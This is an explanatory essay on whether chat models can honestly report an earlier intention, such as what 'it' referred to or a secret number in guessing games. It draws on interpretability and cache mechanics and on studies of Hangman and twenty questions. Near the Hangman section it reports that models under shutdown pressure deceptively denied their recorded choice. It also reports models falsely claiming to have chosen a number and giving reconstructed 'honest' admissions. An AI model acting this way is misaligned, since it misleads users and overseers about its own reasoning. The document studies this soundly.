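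Stone and Stojnić deny that the new names need anyone's intention in order to refer. They imagine a friend who gives the same description of Marion Starlight but has confused the facts and is thinking of Paul Barras, another French revolutionary. They judge that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. This is plausible if the description fits only one person, but "too wide" is much less specific and may be true of both the chart and the table.

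### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether models do have intentions. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many circumstances, and the predictions are easy to work out. For example, if a friend wants coffee, one can predict that she will buy some and won't want more after drinking a lot. Saying that an apple wants to fall is much less useful, because there is no independent way to tell when it wants to. Interpretationism doesn't require consciousness or a particular inner state for each intention.

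Some language model behaviour fits this standard. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students, does research and reads French. The model's weights explain these answers in principle, but assuming that the model believes what it was told makes them far easier to predict. Assuming belief can work even when the model makes something up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything were radically inconsistent, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

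Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have intentions, because an intention normally commits someone to an outcome and closes off other options. Chatbots learn to produce text that a model of human preferences scores highly, and the score might reward certain words whatever they mean. An interpretationist can reply that a model's behaviour can show commitment. If a model recommends a narrower chart and keeps to that plan through several rounds of edits, it behaves as if committed, however it learned to do so.

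Finding a unique referent is harder on this view. Most of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. Asking the model more questions might show which man better explains its answers. The advice about the slide fits an intention to refer to the chart and an intention to refer to the table equally well, so an interpretationist needs other behaviour to choose between them.

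An obvious place to look for what the model meant is its answer to "What did 'it' refer to?" Suppose a developer makes a hundred copies of the conversation, asks each this question, and gets "the chart" 75 times and "the table" 25 times. All the copies had the same text and the same internal states when the model wrote its advice. If an interpretationist looks only at how the model was disposed to behave at that point, the verdict must be the same for every copy, so 25 of the answers are wrong if the model meant the chart. If the answers had split evenly, there would be no good reason to say that the model had meant either.

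Alternatively, the interpretationist could take into account what happens later in each copy. The model would then have meant the chart in 75 conversations and the table in 25, although the conversations were identical when it wrote "it". Each answer about what the model meant would help to make itself true, which is an odd way to understand a statement in the past tense.

Other behaviour would be better evidence than the answer alone. A developer could tell the model to carry out its own advice, if it can edit the slide, or ask it to sketch the result. An intention to refer to the chart would explain the model's behaviour well if it nearly always made the chart narrower, but poorly if it changed the chart in some copies and the table in others. Green accepts that two attributions can sometimes explain an agent's behaviour equally well, in which case there is no fact about which is correct.

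Even consistent behaviour wouldn't show that a later answer was a report of an earlier intention. A different model could take over the conversation after the first had written the advice, read that advice, and make the same changes to the chart. It would behave as though it had meant the chart, but it hadn't written the sentence. Under interpretationism, "I meant the chart" might therefore be true even if the answer didn't depend on any state that selected the chart when the model wrote "it".

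### Whose intention it would be

It is also unclear what the "I" in "I meant the chart" stands for. The same network can take part in many conversations at once, and "it" may refer to a chart in one and a dog in another, so the network's weights alone can't be an intention to refer to this chart. If the assistant is a character that the network plays, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest, the character may have no intention beyond what the text implies, like a character in a novel. A single conversation seems a better candidate, because only the states computed from its text could link this "it" to this chart. But those states also depend on text from other people, which the model may not distinguish from its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 models by presenting the same message as the assistant's, the user's or the system's.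 In 13 of them, the internal states set the assistant's message apart, and seven of these models could also recognise it as their own. This depended on how the conversation labelled the message, not on who had written it. By editing internal states, the researchers could make six models more likely to claim a message labelled as the user's. A model could therefore also mistake a turn written by a developer for its own.

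## What remains of an earlier utterance when the next question arrives

A chat model computes nothing between messages. When the user asks what "it" referred to in an earlier reply, the software gives the model the conversation so far, with the question at the end. The answer can depend on the internal state that produced "it" only if the model can still read that state or recompute it.

### How a later position reads an earlier one

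To get the queries, keys and values that attention uses, the model multiplies the state at each position by three learned matrices in every layer. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the equations for a whole layer. Without details such as how the model keeps track of word order, the part that connects positions is:

q_p = h_p W_Q, k_j = h_j W_K, v_j = h_j W_V

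a_pj = softmax over j of (q_p · k_j / √d)

new h_p = h_p + (Σ_j a_pj v_j) W_O

Here h_p is the state at position p, j runs over p and every position before it, and d is the length of a key. The softmax makes the weights a_pj add up to 1, and the model adds the weighted average of the values to the state at p. A second operation then adjusts the state at each position separately, and the result enters the next layer.

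In the advice about the slide, the state at the semicolon produced the scores from which the software sampled "it". The model then computed states for "it", which helped produce "is too wide".

Later positions can read keys and values from every layer, but each layer computes them from its input. No layer follows the last one, so later positions cannot read its output, which the model uses only to score possible next tokens. If the choice of the chart over the table appeared only in that output, its only lasting effect would be on which token came next.

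The layer in which an earlier choice formed also matters. When the model answers, its tenth layer can read only what entered the tenth layer at earlier positions. If the choice between the chart and the table formed in the twentieth layer, only later layers can read it, which leaves less computation for using it.

Keys and values are also an incomplete copy of the state. According to Qasim and colleagues' figures for a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the state at each position has 2,560 numbers, but each layer derives only 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values. One layer's keys and values can therefore omit a detail that another layer's include. In 29 of this model's 34 layers, a position can attend only to recent text. After a long exchange, only the other five layers give direct access to the original "it".

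### Storing the states or computing them again

Running the whole conversation through the model for every new token would be slow, so the software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache. The cache's contents follow entirely from the tokens and the weights, so it is not a separate record of what the model had in mind. The tokens determine the vectors that enter the first layer, and each layer's keys and values follow from what enters it. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six small models by generating 30 tokens with and without the cache, always taking the highest-scoring token, and the outputs were identical.

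Their proof assumes that the computer performs its operations in the same order both times. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, point out that with 16-bit numbers the order of additions changes how a sum is rounded, and that this order differs slightly with and without a cache. They found that this can lead to different tokens. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) traced differences between a run and its replay to the cache by transplanting the cache from one to the other. So if the state at "it" were almost evenly balanced, a rounding error could tip it towards the chart, and recomputing might tip it back. This exception probably applies only to near ties.

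Processing the whole conversation afresh for each reply does not by itself prevent a model from reporting what it meant. When the model processes the advice again, it computes the same state at the word "it" as before. If that state selected the chart the first time, it does so again, and the model can use that state when it generates the answer. The model may instead work out the referent from the surrounding words, and only experiments can show which of these happens.

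Strictly speaking, a recomputed state is a second event, even if its contents are the same. Suppose a researcher changes the state at "it" so that the word refers to the table, without changing any of the text. The change can affect the answer only if the server still has the cache, because otherwise the model recomputes the unaltered state from the text. On the strictest definition, the same answer could be a report while the cache lasts and a reconstruction once the server deletes it.

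If Maya forgot what she meant, reread the conversation and had the same thought again, many people would call that a reconstruction. The model's case is different because it repeats its original computation, while Maya might easily have a different thought the second time. A recomputed state is just as useful to a user who wants to know what the advice was about, so it makes little sense for the answer's status as a report to depend on when a server clears its memory.

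The states also don't show who wrote a sentence, because the model computes the same states whether the software drew the words from the model's scores or a developer typed them into the model's turn. Even if a developer wrote the advice, the state at "it" may select the chart, and the model may use that state when it answers, but the state is then an interpretation of somebody else's sentence. An answer is a report only if the state it draws on also helped to produce the words.

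### Which choices can leave a trace

Let x stand for all the tokens up to the end of the advice, and W for the weights. Apart from rounding, every state the model has computed so far is a function of these two:

states = f(x, W)

Random draws affect the states only through x, so two runs with the same x have the same states. A choice that was specific to one run and never written down would have to differ between two such runs. The states therefore can't contain it, and strictly speaking the model never made it. But a choice determined by the context can be part of f(x, W). The states at "it" or "wide" can pick out the chart even though the words don't, and later positions can read those states.

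Randomly sampled words can also become context for what the model computes later. Suppose the model's state at the semicolon favours neither object, and the software samples "it is too wide" in one run and "its rows are too long" in another. The difference is due to chance, but in the second run "rows" is now part of the text, and every later state can favour the table because of it.

Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) make a stronger claim in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, which discusses assistants that say they have thought of a secret five-digit number. They argue that if a model "decides" on a number without writing it down, the decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware", because the cache is computed from the tokens and contains no information beyond them.

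The cache from an earlier reply depends on the model's weights as well as the tokens, so it may hold a preference that the visible conversation doesn't show. Shkolnikov imagines telling a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". The weights might make the model favour 7 after exactly these words. That preference could then be present in the states at "DONE" in every run, where a researcher with access to the model could look for it, but a user who sees only the conversation could not. The cache would not hold a number that differed between reruns. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for models that see only the visible conversation.

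A 7 chosen this way is a poor secret, because everyone who opens the game with the same words gets the same number. This is no drawback for a pronoun, because speakers normally rely on context to make clear what "it" refers to, so the same conversation should lead to the same referent. A model with no private place to store an arbitrary choice may therefore still be able to mean the chart by "it", even though it is badly equipped to hold a secret number.

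### Why consistent answers prove little

When the context leaves the referent open, a model can still give answers that look like reports. The following example is an idealisation. A model is writing a story about two women, Maya and Sita, who have nothing to do with the slide. The next sentence is equally likely to be about either. If it is about Maya, it starts with "she" with probability 0.8. If it is about Sita, the probability is 0.4. The model doesn't pick a woman first. It computes one overall probability:

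P(she) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

Suppose the software draws "she". Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the sentence is about Maya:

P(Maya | she) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 2/3

The user stops the model here and asks, "Who did you mean?" If the model's answer follows these probabilities, sampling gives "Maya" two times in three and "Sita" one time in three. Greedy decoding always gives "Maya", the more probable name. The model's state at "she" was the same in all these cases.

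The model's state favoured Maya, but not strongly enough to say that the model meant her rather than Sita. If the user hadn't interrupted, the story would have continued about Sita in a third of runs from the same state and the same "she". There is no obvious point at which a tendency becomes a choice, but if the two starting probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.01, the probability of Maya would have been nearly 99%, and it would be much more reasonable to say that the context had settled who "she" was.

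A program could flip a coin before it writes to pick one woman, store her name, and start the sentence with "she" at that woman's rate. When asked whom it meant, it reads out the stored name. In runs where it wrote "she", it says "Maya" two times in three, as the model does. The overall frequencies are the same, although only the program gives genuine reports. Kocakir and Ugurdag make the same point about number games, where an ideal player that leaves its number open and always stays consistent with its earlier answers produces the same pattern of results as an honest one.

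Copying a conversation right after "she" and asking each copy the question can distinguish the program from the model. All copies of the program give the same name, while two copies of the model disagree 4 times in 9 when sampling is on. With greedy decoding, the model's copies always agree too, so perfect agreement doesn't show that a choice was made earlier.

Agreement within one conversation is even weaker evidence. Once the model has answered "I meant Maya", those words are part of the context, and it can repeat them when the user asks again. The story can also make agreement more likely. Suppose the sentence continues "she picked up her violin", and this continuation is three times as likely for Maya as for Sita. The odds for Maya rise from 2:1 to 6:1, and the model now names her six times in seven. Anyone who knew that Maya was more likely to be the violinist could have drawn the same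 conclusion.

Post-training may make a real model name one woman far more often than the story warrants. Consistent answers would then be even weaker evidence that the model is reporting an earlier intention.

### Where a system can keep the referent

Kocakir and Ugurdag go through the places where a chat system keeps information and ask whether each could hold a secret number. Applied to the referent of "it", with a row added for summaries, their list looks like this:

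| Place | How long it lasts | What it can hold about "it" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until the developer changes the model | General tendencies in using pronouns, but nothing about this slide |
| Visible conversation | While it fits in the model's input | Whatever the words reveal |
| Key-value cache | Usually one request, sometimes longer | Any choice that the tokens and weights settle |
| Hidden reasoning | One turn or many, depending on the model and settings | A run-specific choice, if the model wrote it down |
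| Summary of earlier turns | While it stands in for the original text | The reading that the summary happens to give |
| Long-term memory | Across conversations | Mostly facts about the user |
| File or database outside the model | As long as the developer keeps it | Anything the model or the software saves there |

Companies sometimes reuse the cache when the next request starts with exactly the same text and reaches the same machine, but this only saves computation. Long-term memory is unlikely to record what a pronoun referred to. OpenAI says ChatGPT may list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails as sources under a reply. ChatGPT Voice runs on GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, its default session gives the model no extra private place to store a choice.

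### Hidden reasoning that names the referent

Hidden reasoning is the most important addition to the visible text because, if it names the chart, it can preserve even a run-specific choice.

A later answer that draws on this record doesn't meet Lindsey's requirement that a state influence the description internally, because the influence passes through text. But the user can't see that text, so the answer contains information that a colleague reading the screen doesn't have, like an answer from someone consulting private notes. The record helps only if it is specific enough. If the reasoning describes problems with both the chart and the table, "it" may remain as ambiguous as before.

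Many models no longer discard their reasoning at the end of each turn. Baldelli and colleagues assume that chat systems do, and they give examples from ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI changed its default with GPT-5.6, and its *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning among the features of the newer family. On models that support both settings, developers can choose between "current_turn" and "all_turns", and each response shows which setting applied.

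Anthropic keeps reasoning from all earlier turns by default on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later models in those lines, and on the Fable and Mythos models. The developer's program receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and sends it back with the next request. The server then decrypts it so that the model can reread all of it.

Even with these models, the record may be missing, because recent Claude models determine how much to reason and may skip reasoning for a simple request, such as advice about a slide.

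Switching models can remove the record too. Among other Claude models, only the matching Mythos 5.2 can read Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning. If a user gets the advice from Fable 5.2 and then asks Claude Opus 5.5 about it, Opus receives the advice without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI removes reasoning when a developer switches to another model family or a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also does so when someone edits the text that came before the reasoning. Anthropic's newest models make a similar check, and an edit may cause the whole request to fail. Anthropic says its own products, including claude.ai, keep the earlier text intact.

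Removing the reasoning also changes the model's state at words it has already written. When the model wrote "it", its state could draw on the hidden reasoning about the chart. Claude Haiku 4.5 loses its reasoning after each turn, so it then has to recompute the state at "it" without those tokens. The new state may favour the table, even though the visible sentence hasn't changed.

Something similar happened by accident in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on March 26, 2026 that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see what it had done, but was working "increasingly without memory of why" it had done so. Users noticed repetition and odd decisions, and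 Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. If a user had asked during such a session what an earlier remark referred to, the model would have had to rely on the remaining text, however confident its answer sounded.

### When the software cuts or summarises the conversation

Very long conversations exceed the amount of text a model can take in. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the limit at up to a million tokens, depending on the model, and notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can drop the oldest material first. Once the advice about the slide is gone, the model can't recompute the state behind "it" and can only use what later messages reveal, such as a user's remark that the smaller chart looks better.

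Cutting earlier messages can change what "it" seems to refer to, even if the advice containing the word remains. Suppose the user complained in the first message that the chart kept running off the page, and this made the model's state at "it" favour the chart. If the software drops that message and the model processes the rest again, its state at "it" may favour the table instead.

Some systems instead delete old entries from the cache but keep the newer ones. The model computed the newer entries while the deleted text was present, so they can still reflect that text, and a message the model can no longer read directly may still influence it. This kind of memory is unreliable. When Qasim and colleagues tested five ways of deleting cache entries, only 5 to 28% of the output tokens matched those from a full cache.

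Software can also replace earlier turns with a shorter summary, a process known as compaction. The summary may resolve an ambiguity in the original. For example, it might say, "The assistant advised moving the chart because it was too wide for its place." If the user then asks what "it" referred to, the model can answer "the chart" by reading the summary. It will probably give the same answer each time, even if "it" could have meant either the chart or the table until the summary was written.

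## Games in which a model says it has secretly chosen something

In some guessing games, the host picks a word or a number, keeps it secret and answers questions about it. Chat models agree to be the host, and at the end they say what they were thinking of. If a model never wrote its choice down, even in hidden reasoning, that statement usually isn't a report of an earlier choice, because an unwritten random choice leaves no trace in the model's later states. The statement is testable because the rules of the game determine how a host with a real secret would have to answer.

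### Asking twice for the same secret

Shanahan and colleagues based their argument on the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chat model to think of an object, asks it yes/no questions and then gives up. The model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates this last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. A person who had been thinking of a piano from the start would say "a piano" both times.

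On their account, a set of objects remains possible, and each of the model's answers rules out those that no longer fit. They meant this to describe the model's behaviour, and took no position on whether the network represents the objects internally.

If the model names different objects when the user regenerates its final answer, random sampling picked the object, though the model may still have had a favourite. If it names a piano every time, the user can't tell whether it favoured the piano from the start or only after its twenty answers had ruled out most other things.

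### A theorem about Hangman

In Hangman, the host shows a blank for each letter of a secret word and fills in the letters that the player guesses correctly. Baldelli and colleagues used the game to turn the argument into a theorem. It concerns "public-only" agents, whose replies depend only on the visible conversation and on chance. The agent has to pick a secret and then follow a rule that determines each reply from the secret and the conversation so far. The theorem states that no public-only agent can guarantee both of these properties:

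- Hidden-state consistency: there is one fixed secret for which every reply is the one the rule requires.
- Public underdetermination: until the rules of the game single out the secret, the conversation also fits at least one other.

Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", which could still be "cake" or "game", and the player guesses "k". A host whose word is "cake" must fill in the third letter, while a host whose word is "game" must say there is no "k". A public-only agent sees the same text in both cases. Even if it samples its reply at random, its probability of filling in the letter is the same in both, so it can't be certain to reply correctly in both.

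The proof assumes that the secret can vary while the visible text stays the same. This assumption fails for a program that always uses the word "planet" and works out each reply from that word. Its replies depend only on the visible conversation and always match one fixed secret, and for most of the game the player can't tell whether the secret is "planet" or another word. The program therefore has both properties, so the theorem is false as worded. The proof does show that a public-only agent can't play correctly for every possible secret.

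A language model's weights could play the same role as the program's built-in word, so the theorem leaves room for a secret that the opening text and the weights already determine. This holds even if, as a defender of the theorem could say, the program never chooses anything because its word is the same in every game.

Models name some secret words more often than others. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B most often said "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B most often said "python". But a word that a model often names at the end may not have guided its earlier replies.

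### Copying the game

To check this, Baldelli and colleagues used a fork test, in which they copied a conversation at one point and asked each copy a different question. A scripted player first explained the rules and guessed three letters. They then told one copy to reveal the secret and asked each of the others whether it was a particular word. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others chosen to fit the conversation. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. It also failed if it had already given the secret away.

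They also tested a diagnosis game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. If the model hasn't actually chosen an illness, a student who reasons well may still get the diagnosis "wrong". Each model played each game 50 times in each condition. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among two GPT-OSS models and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

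| What the model could consult | Hangman | Diagnosis game |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Visible conversation plus four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes that it rewrites after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems mostly stored information that was already in the conversation, such as the rules and the player's guesses. The private notes could contain a line such as "Secret word: planet". They worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning, which took roughly ten times as much text. Qwen3 32B, which often revealed the illness during the diagnosis game, has the lowest scores in the last two rows of the diagnosis column.

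Without a record of the secret, models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually said no to every candidate, including the one it had revealed in another copy. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several candidates. Both patterns are evidence that the model had not been keeping the revealed word as its secret. The result didn't depend much on when the researchers copied the game. With only the visible conversation, GPT-OSS 120B passed in 8–18% of Hangman games copied after two, four, six or eight turns.

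Many current models keep their reasoning from earlier turns, so they should do much better at Hangman than these plain versions if they write the word in that reasoning. Gemini 3's reasoning apparently didn't carry over when Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with it in the Gemini app in November 2025. The app displayed a summary of the model's reasoning, which named the word "GALAXY" in the first turn. When the player asked for an "A", the next summary named "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no "A".

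The researchers then asked it to be completely honest about whether it had a word. Gemini admitted that none was written in the conversation and said, "I wasn't checking against one specific word". But according to the summary, it had checked the letter against "JUNGLE". It had also picked "GALAXY" a turn earlier, so it did have a choice to report. Its candid-sounding admission was probably a reconstruction from general knowledge of how chat models work.

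Writing the choice down doesn't guarantee honest answers either. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) had three models write their selected object in every reply of a twenty-questions game, then copied the game and asked each copy about a different object. When the instructions didn't mention losing, none of the models denied all the objects. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash denied them all in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o still never did. The researchers call this deception. At the least, a model can give answers that contradict its choice even when that choice is written in the conversation.

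### Favourite numbers

The opening text can nearly determine a choice that looks free. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked small Qwen3 models for a number between 1 and 30. A model with no preference would give each number a probability of about 3%. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79%, and a related version gave it 82%. The larger Qwen3-8B split almost all of its probability between 15 and 17.

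If a model with such a strong favourite had to keep its number secret, it might well name 17 every time someone later asked for the number. But these favourites depend on how the request is worded. When the range was 1 to 40, 17 made up only 2% of Qwen3-4B's replies across 16 versions of the request. A game adds many questions and answers before the host reveals its number, and any of them could change the favourite.

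Huang and Liu also showed that a preference can carry over from one token to the next without appearing in the text. Just before Qwen3-4B answered, they increased one number in its internal computation, which changed the answer from 17 to 15. Qwen3-4B writes these answers one digit at a time, and they removed the change before the model processed the "1". The text so far was the same with or without the change, but the second digit still differed. They traced part of the effect to keys and values stored at the earlier position. This difference could not arise naturally between two runs with the same text, but if the text itself produces a preference, later tokens can draw on it in the same way.

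Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested secret numbers directly. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, and the conversation continued with an acknowledgement that the model had done so. They then asked about a single number, for example whether it was 7, and repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers. If a host really has a number x and answers honestly, it says yes to i only when x = i, so the rates of "yes" must add up to 1:

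Σ_i P(yes to i) = Σ_i P(x = i) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was within 0.05 of zero. These models had supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10, but they answered "no" to nearly every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating whether a guess would be right. A guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, so "no" is the more likely answer.

A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 did much better, with a total of 1.09. It said yes to 7 in 61% of trials, and in 90% at a temperature of 0.1. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, so on average it accepted about two of the three numbers, and only 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20. These results count against the idea that the opening text had settled the model on 7, as it settles the "planet" program on its word. A total of 1 is weak evidence anyway, because a model that said yes to each of ten numbers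 a tenth of the time would also reach it.

### Whether the secret drifts or never existed

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's supposed secret choice from turn to turn. The researchers gave the model ten numbers or ten objects, labelled 0 to 9, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked it yes/no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model for the label of its choice, so the question didn't affect the main game.

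In nearly every game, the answer changed at least once. GPT-4o named a different number from the previous turn 43% of the time and a different object 23% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number at every turn, but its object only 12% of the time. Another model checked GPT-4o's yes/no answers and found no contradictions, so the player would have had no reason to suspect the changes.

Luo and colleagues describe this as a hidden goal that drifts, which assumes that the model had already chosen something. Shkolnikov thinks they have made the error of deferred commitment, mistaking a later answer for evidence of an earlier choice.

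To test this, Shkolnikov showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". A script inserted that word, so no random draw could have made the runs differ before the models were asked for their choice. Their answers were spread across all ten options and changed during the game much as Luo and colleagues had found.

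Another condition added the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned option 8 a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift almost disappeared. When asked instead for the number listed at that position, they gave the correct one in all 160 cases. In a further test, the script wrote a sampled option into the conversation, and later answers agreed with that option about 99% of the time. When asked why, the models gave reasons for that option, as people in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing a photograph they hadn't picked.

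So these models could easily keep a secret once it was in their text. The spread of answers also suggests that the opening text hadn't determined a single option, whereas for some Qwen models it nearly determines the answer 17.

This criticism doesn't undermine all of the study by Luo and colleagues. They set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, so randomness in the host's replies can't explain most of the changes. They define the model's "belief" as a set of probabilities over the ten candidates, which doesn't require it to have chosen one, and these probabilities did shift. They also found that the answer stayed stable when the choice was in the text. But they can't show that a model abandoned its original target, because their only evidence of that target was its answer to an earlier copy of the question.

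They also trained a Qwen model to keep its later answers close to its first one. After training, its answer changed in 14% of turns, down from 37%, but its yes/no replies still contradicted each other in every game. The model had learned to name the same secret more consistently without keeping its replies consistent with a secret. Similarly, a model could learn to say "I meant the chart" every time, even if the chart had played no part in its advice.

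### A host with no number

A model hosting a game of twenty questions could give consistent yes/no answers without ever choosing a secret word, by checking each new answer against its earlier ones. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) scored models in this role only on whether they contradicted themselves, so the 95.5% success rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro doesn't prove that it had chosen a word.

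Kocakir and Ugurdag worked out how well such a host can do at Bulls-and-Cows. The secret is one of the 27,216 five-digit numbers with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many others are in the number but in the wrong place. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

The host with no secret starts each turn by listing all the numbers that fit its earlier answers. It picks one at random, scores the guess against that number, and then discards the number. This host never contradicts itself, and its games are exactly like those of an honest host who picks a number at random before the first guess.

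To see why, suppose N numbers still fit and n of them would give a particular score for the next guess. As far as the player knows, an honest host is equally likely to have chosen any of the N numbers, so the chance of that score is n/N. The host with no secret picks from the same N numbers, so the chance of that score is also n/N. This holds at every turn, so any complete game is equally likely with either host. When Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated 300 games with each host, the player needed 5.92 guesses on average in both cases.

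The host with no secret can end the game by naming a number that fits everything it said, but "I was thinking of 73685" would still be false. The record of the game could not show this, but a fork test run while several numbers still fit usually would. A third host also had no secret and never contradicted itself, but it always gave the score that left the most numbers possible, which made games 41% longer for the player.

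Keeping the answers consistent is hard. By the fifth turn in the simulation, a host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79% of games, and even one that took them into account on 95% of turns had contradicted itself in 12%.

On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games in Turkish with ChatGPT Voice. In every game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number and later contradicted itself. The first contradiction in each game came between the fourth and seventh answers. In one game, ChatGPT's first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the player guessed that number, ChatGPT answered +2 instead of +5, the score for a correct guess.

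In four of the five games, ChatGPT named a number when the player gave up and asked for it. In the first game it named 12450, which conflicted with all eight answers it had given. No number fitted all eight answers, but someone reading the conversation could have found three numbers that fitted the first three answers. So 12450 was a poor guess even as a reconstruction from the conversation. In the fifth game, ChatGPT said it had forgotten its number, which still implies that there had been one. Five games on one account are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a model's claim to have chosen a number can be worthless as evidence that it did.

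Contradictions alone don't prove that a model has no secret. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant, and the model contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. When they named the object for it at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of its contradictions therefore probably came less from lacking a secret than from the difficulty of answering so many comparisons correctly.

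Kocakir and Ugurdag propose letting a server pick the number and score the guesses. Before the first guess, the server would publish a hash, a code that commits it to the number without revealing it, and the player could check the number against the hash at the end. Shanahan and colleagues had similarly suggested that a model could write its object into the visible conversation in coded form. With the server, if the model announced that the number had been 73685 all along, the announcement would be true, but the model would be repeating the server's record of a number it had neither chosen nor known during the game.

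### From secret words to pronouns

The failures at Hangman don't show that models mean nothing in particular by their pronouns. When a model advises a user to "Move the chart next to the table; it is too wide," it hasn't been asked to hide anything, as it is in Hangman. The context usually favours one referent for a pronoun, and when the context settles the choice, the model doesn't need a private record of it.

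The closest parallel to Shkolnikov's game is an ambiguous sentence whose context doesn't favour either object. This would be the case if the user had described the chart and the table in the same terms and complained about neither. The model could still answer "I meant the chart", and models in these games readily make such claims about choices they never made.

A developer could also apply a fork test to the slide. They would ask the model what "it" referred to in one copy of the conversation, whether it referred to the chart in a second, and whether it referred to the table in a third. If the model said yes in both the second and third copies, neither answer would deserve much trust. A user who asks only "Did you mean the table?" can't detect this, because they have no other copy in which to ask about the chart.

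Passing this test would show less than passing the Hangman version, where all five candidate words fit the visible game. The sentence about the slide gives a reader some reason to prefer the chart, so a model could pass just by rereading it. To find out whether the model does more than reread, researchers have to examine or change its internal states.

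## Evidence that models settle content before writing and consult it later

A model genuinely reports an earlier intention only if it settled the choice while writing and its later answer depends on that choice. Researchers have found better evidence of both conditions in experiments other than guessing games. They have studied topics and words that the context favours, and have changed a model's internal states without changing the text.

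### Topics settled in advance

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a post-trained model and its base model eight requests that left the choice of topic to the model, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Each request asked for a different kind of thing. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each model at temperature 1 and recorded the topics. For all eight requests, the post-trained model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share of them were about the most common topic.

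The 50 answers to a request all started from the same text, so the more they agree, the more the request and the weights had already settled the topic. G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first word, but the counts don't quite establish this. The model might write "One food I find interesting is" without representing any food, and compute its strong favourite only when it has to name one. Its answers would be just as uniform.

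G. and Lindsey summarise several studies of hidden states, which give stronger evidence of early planning. In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues showed that a single hidden state carries information about tokens two or three steps ahead. Zhichen Dong and colleagues found in 2025 that the states at the end of a prompt carry information about the whole answer, such as its length or which multiple-choice option the model will pick. In the same year, a team that included Lindsey found that Claude, when writing rhyming verse, settled on the last word of a line before writing the words that lead up to it.

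So an internal state can represent a word that isn't in the text yet. But rhymes can't show whether Claude could later report its plan, because the planned word ends up in the poem, where Claude can read it.

### When the opening words are off topic

G. and Lindsey also tested how a model reacts when its reply departs from the topic it favours. They measured entropy, which expresses how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

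H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. In the earlier example, where "cat" had a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099, the entropy is 0.85. It would be 0 if the model were certain of the next word, and 1.10 if all three words were equally likely.

Each open request had a partner that named a topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting." The researchers prefilled the model's answers to both requests with the first few words of its answer to the partner, such as "Haggis is". For all eight topics, the rest of the post-trained model's answer had higher entropy after the open request than after the partner. In the base model the pattern reversed, perhaps because "Haggis is" settles the topic, which the open request had left open.

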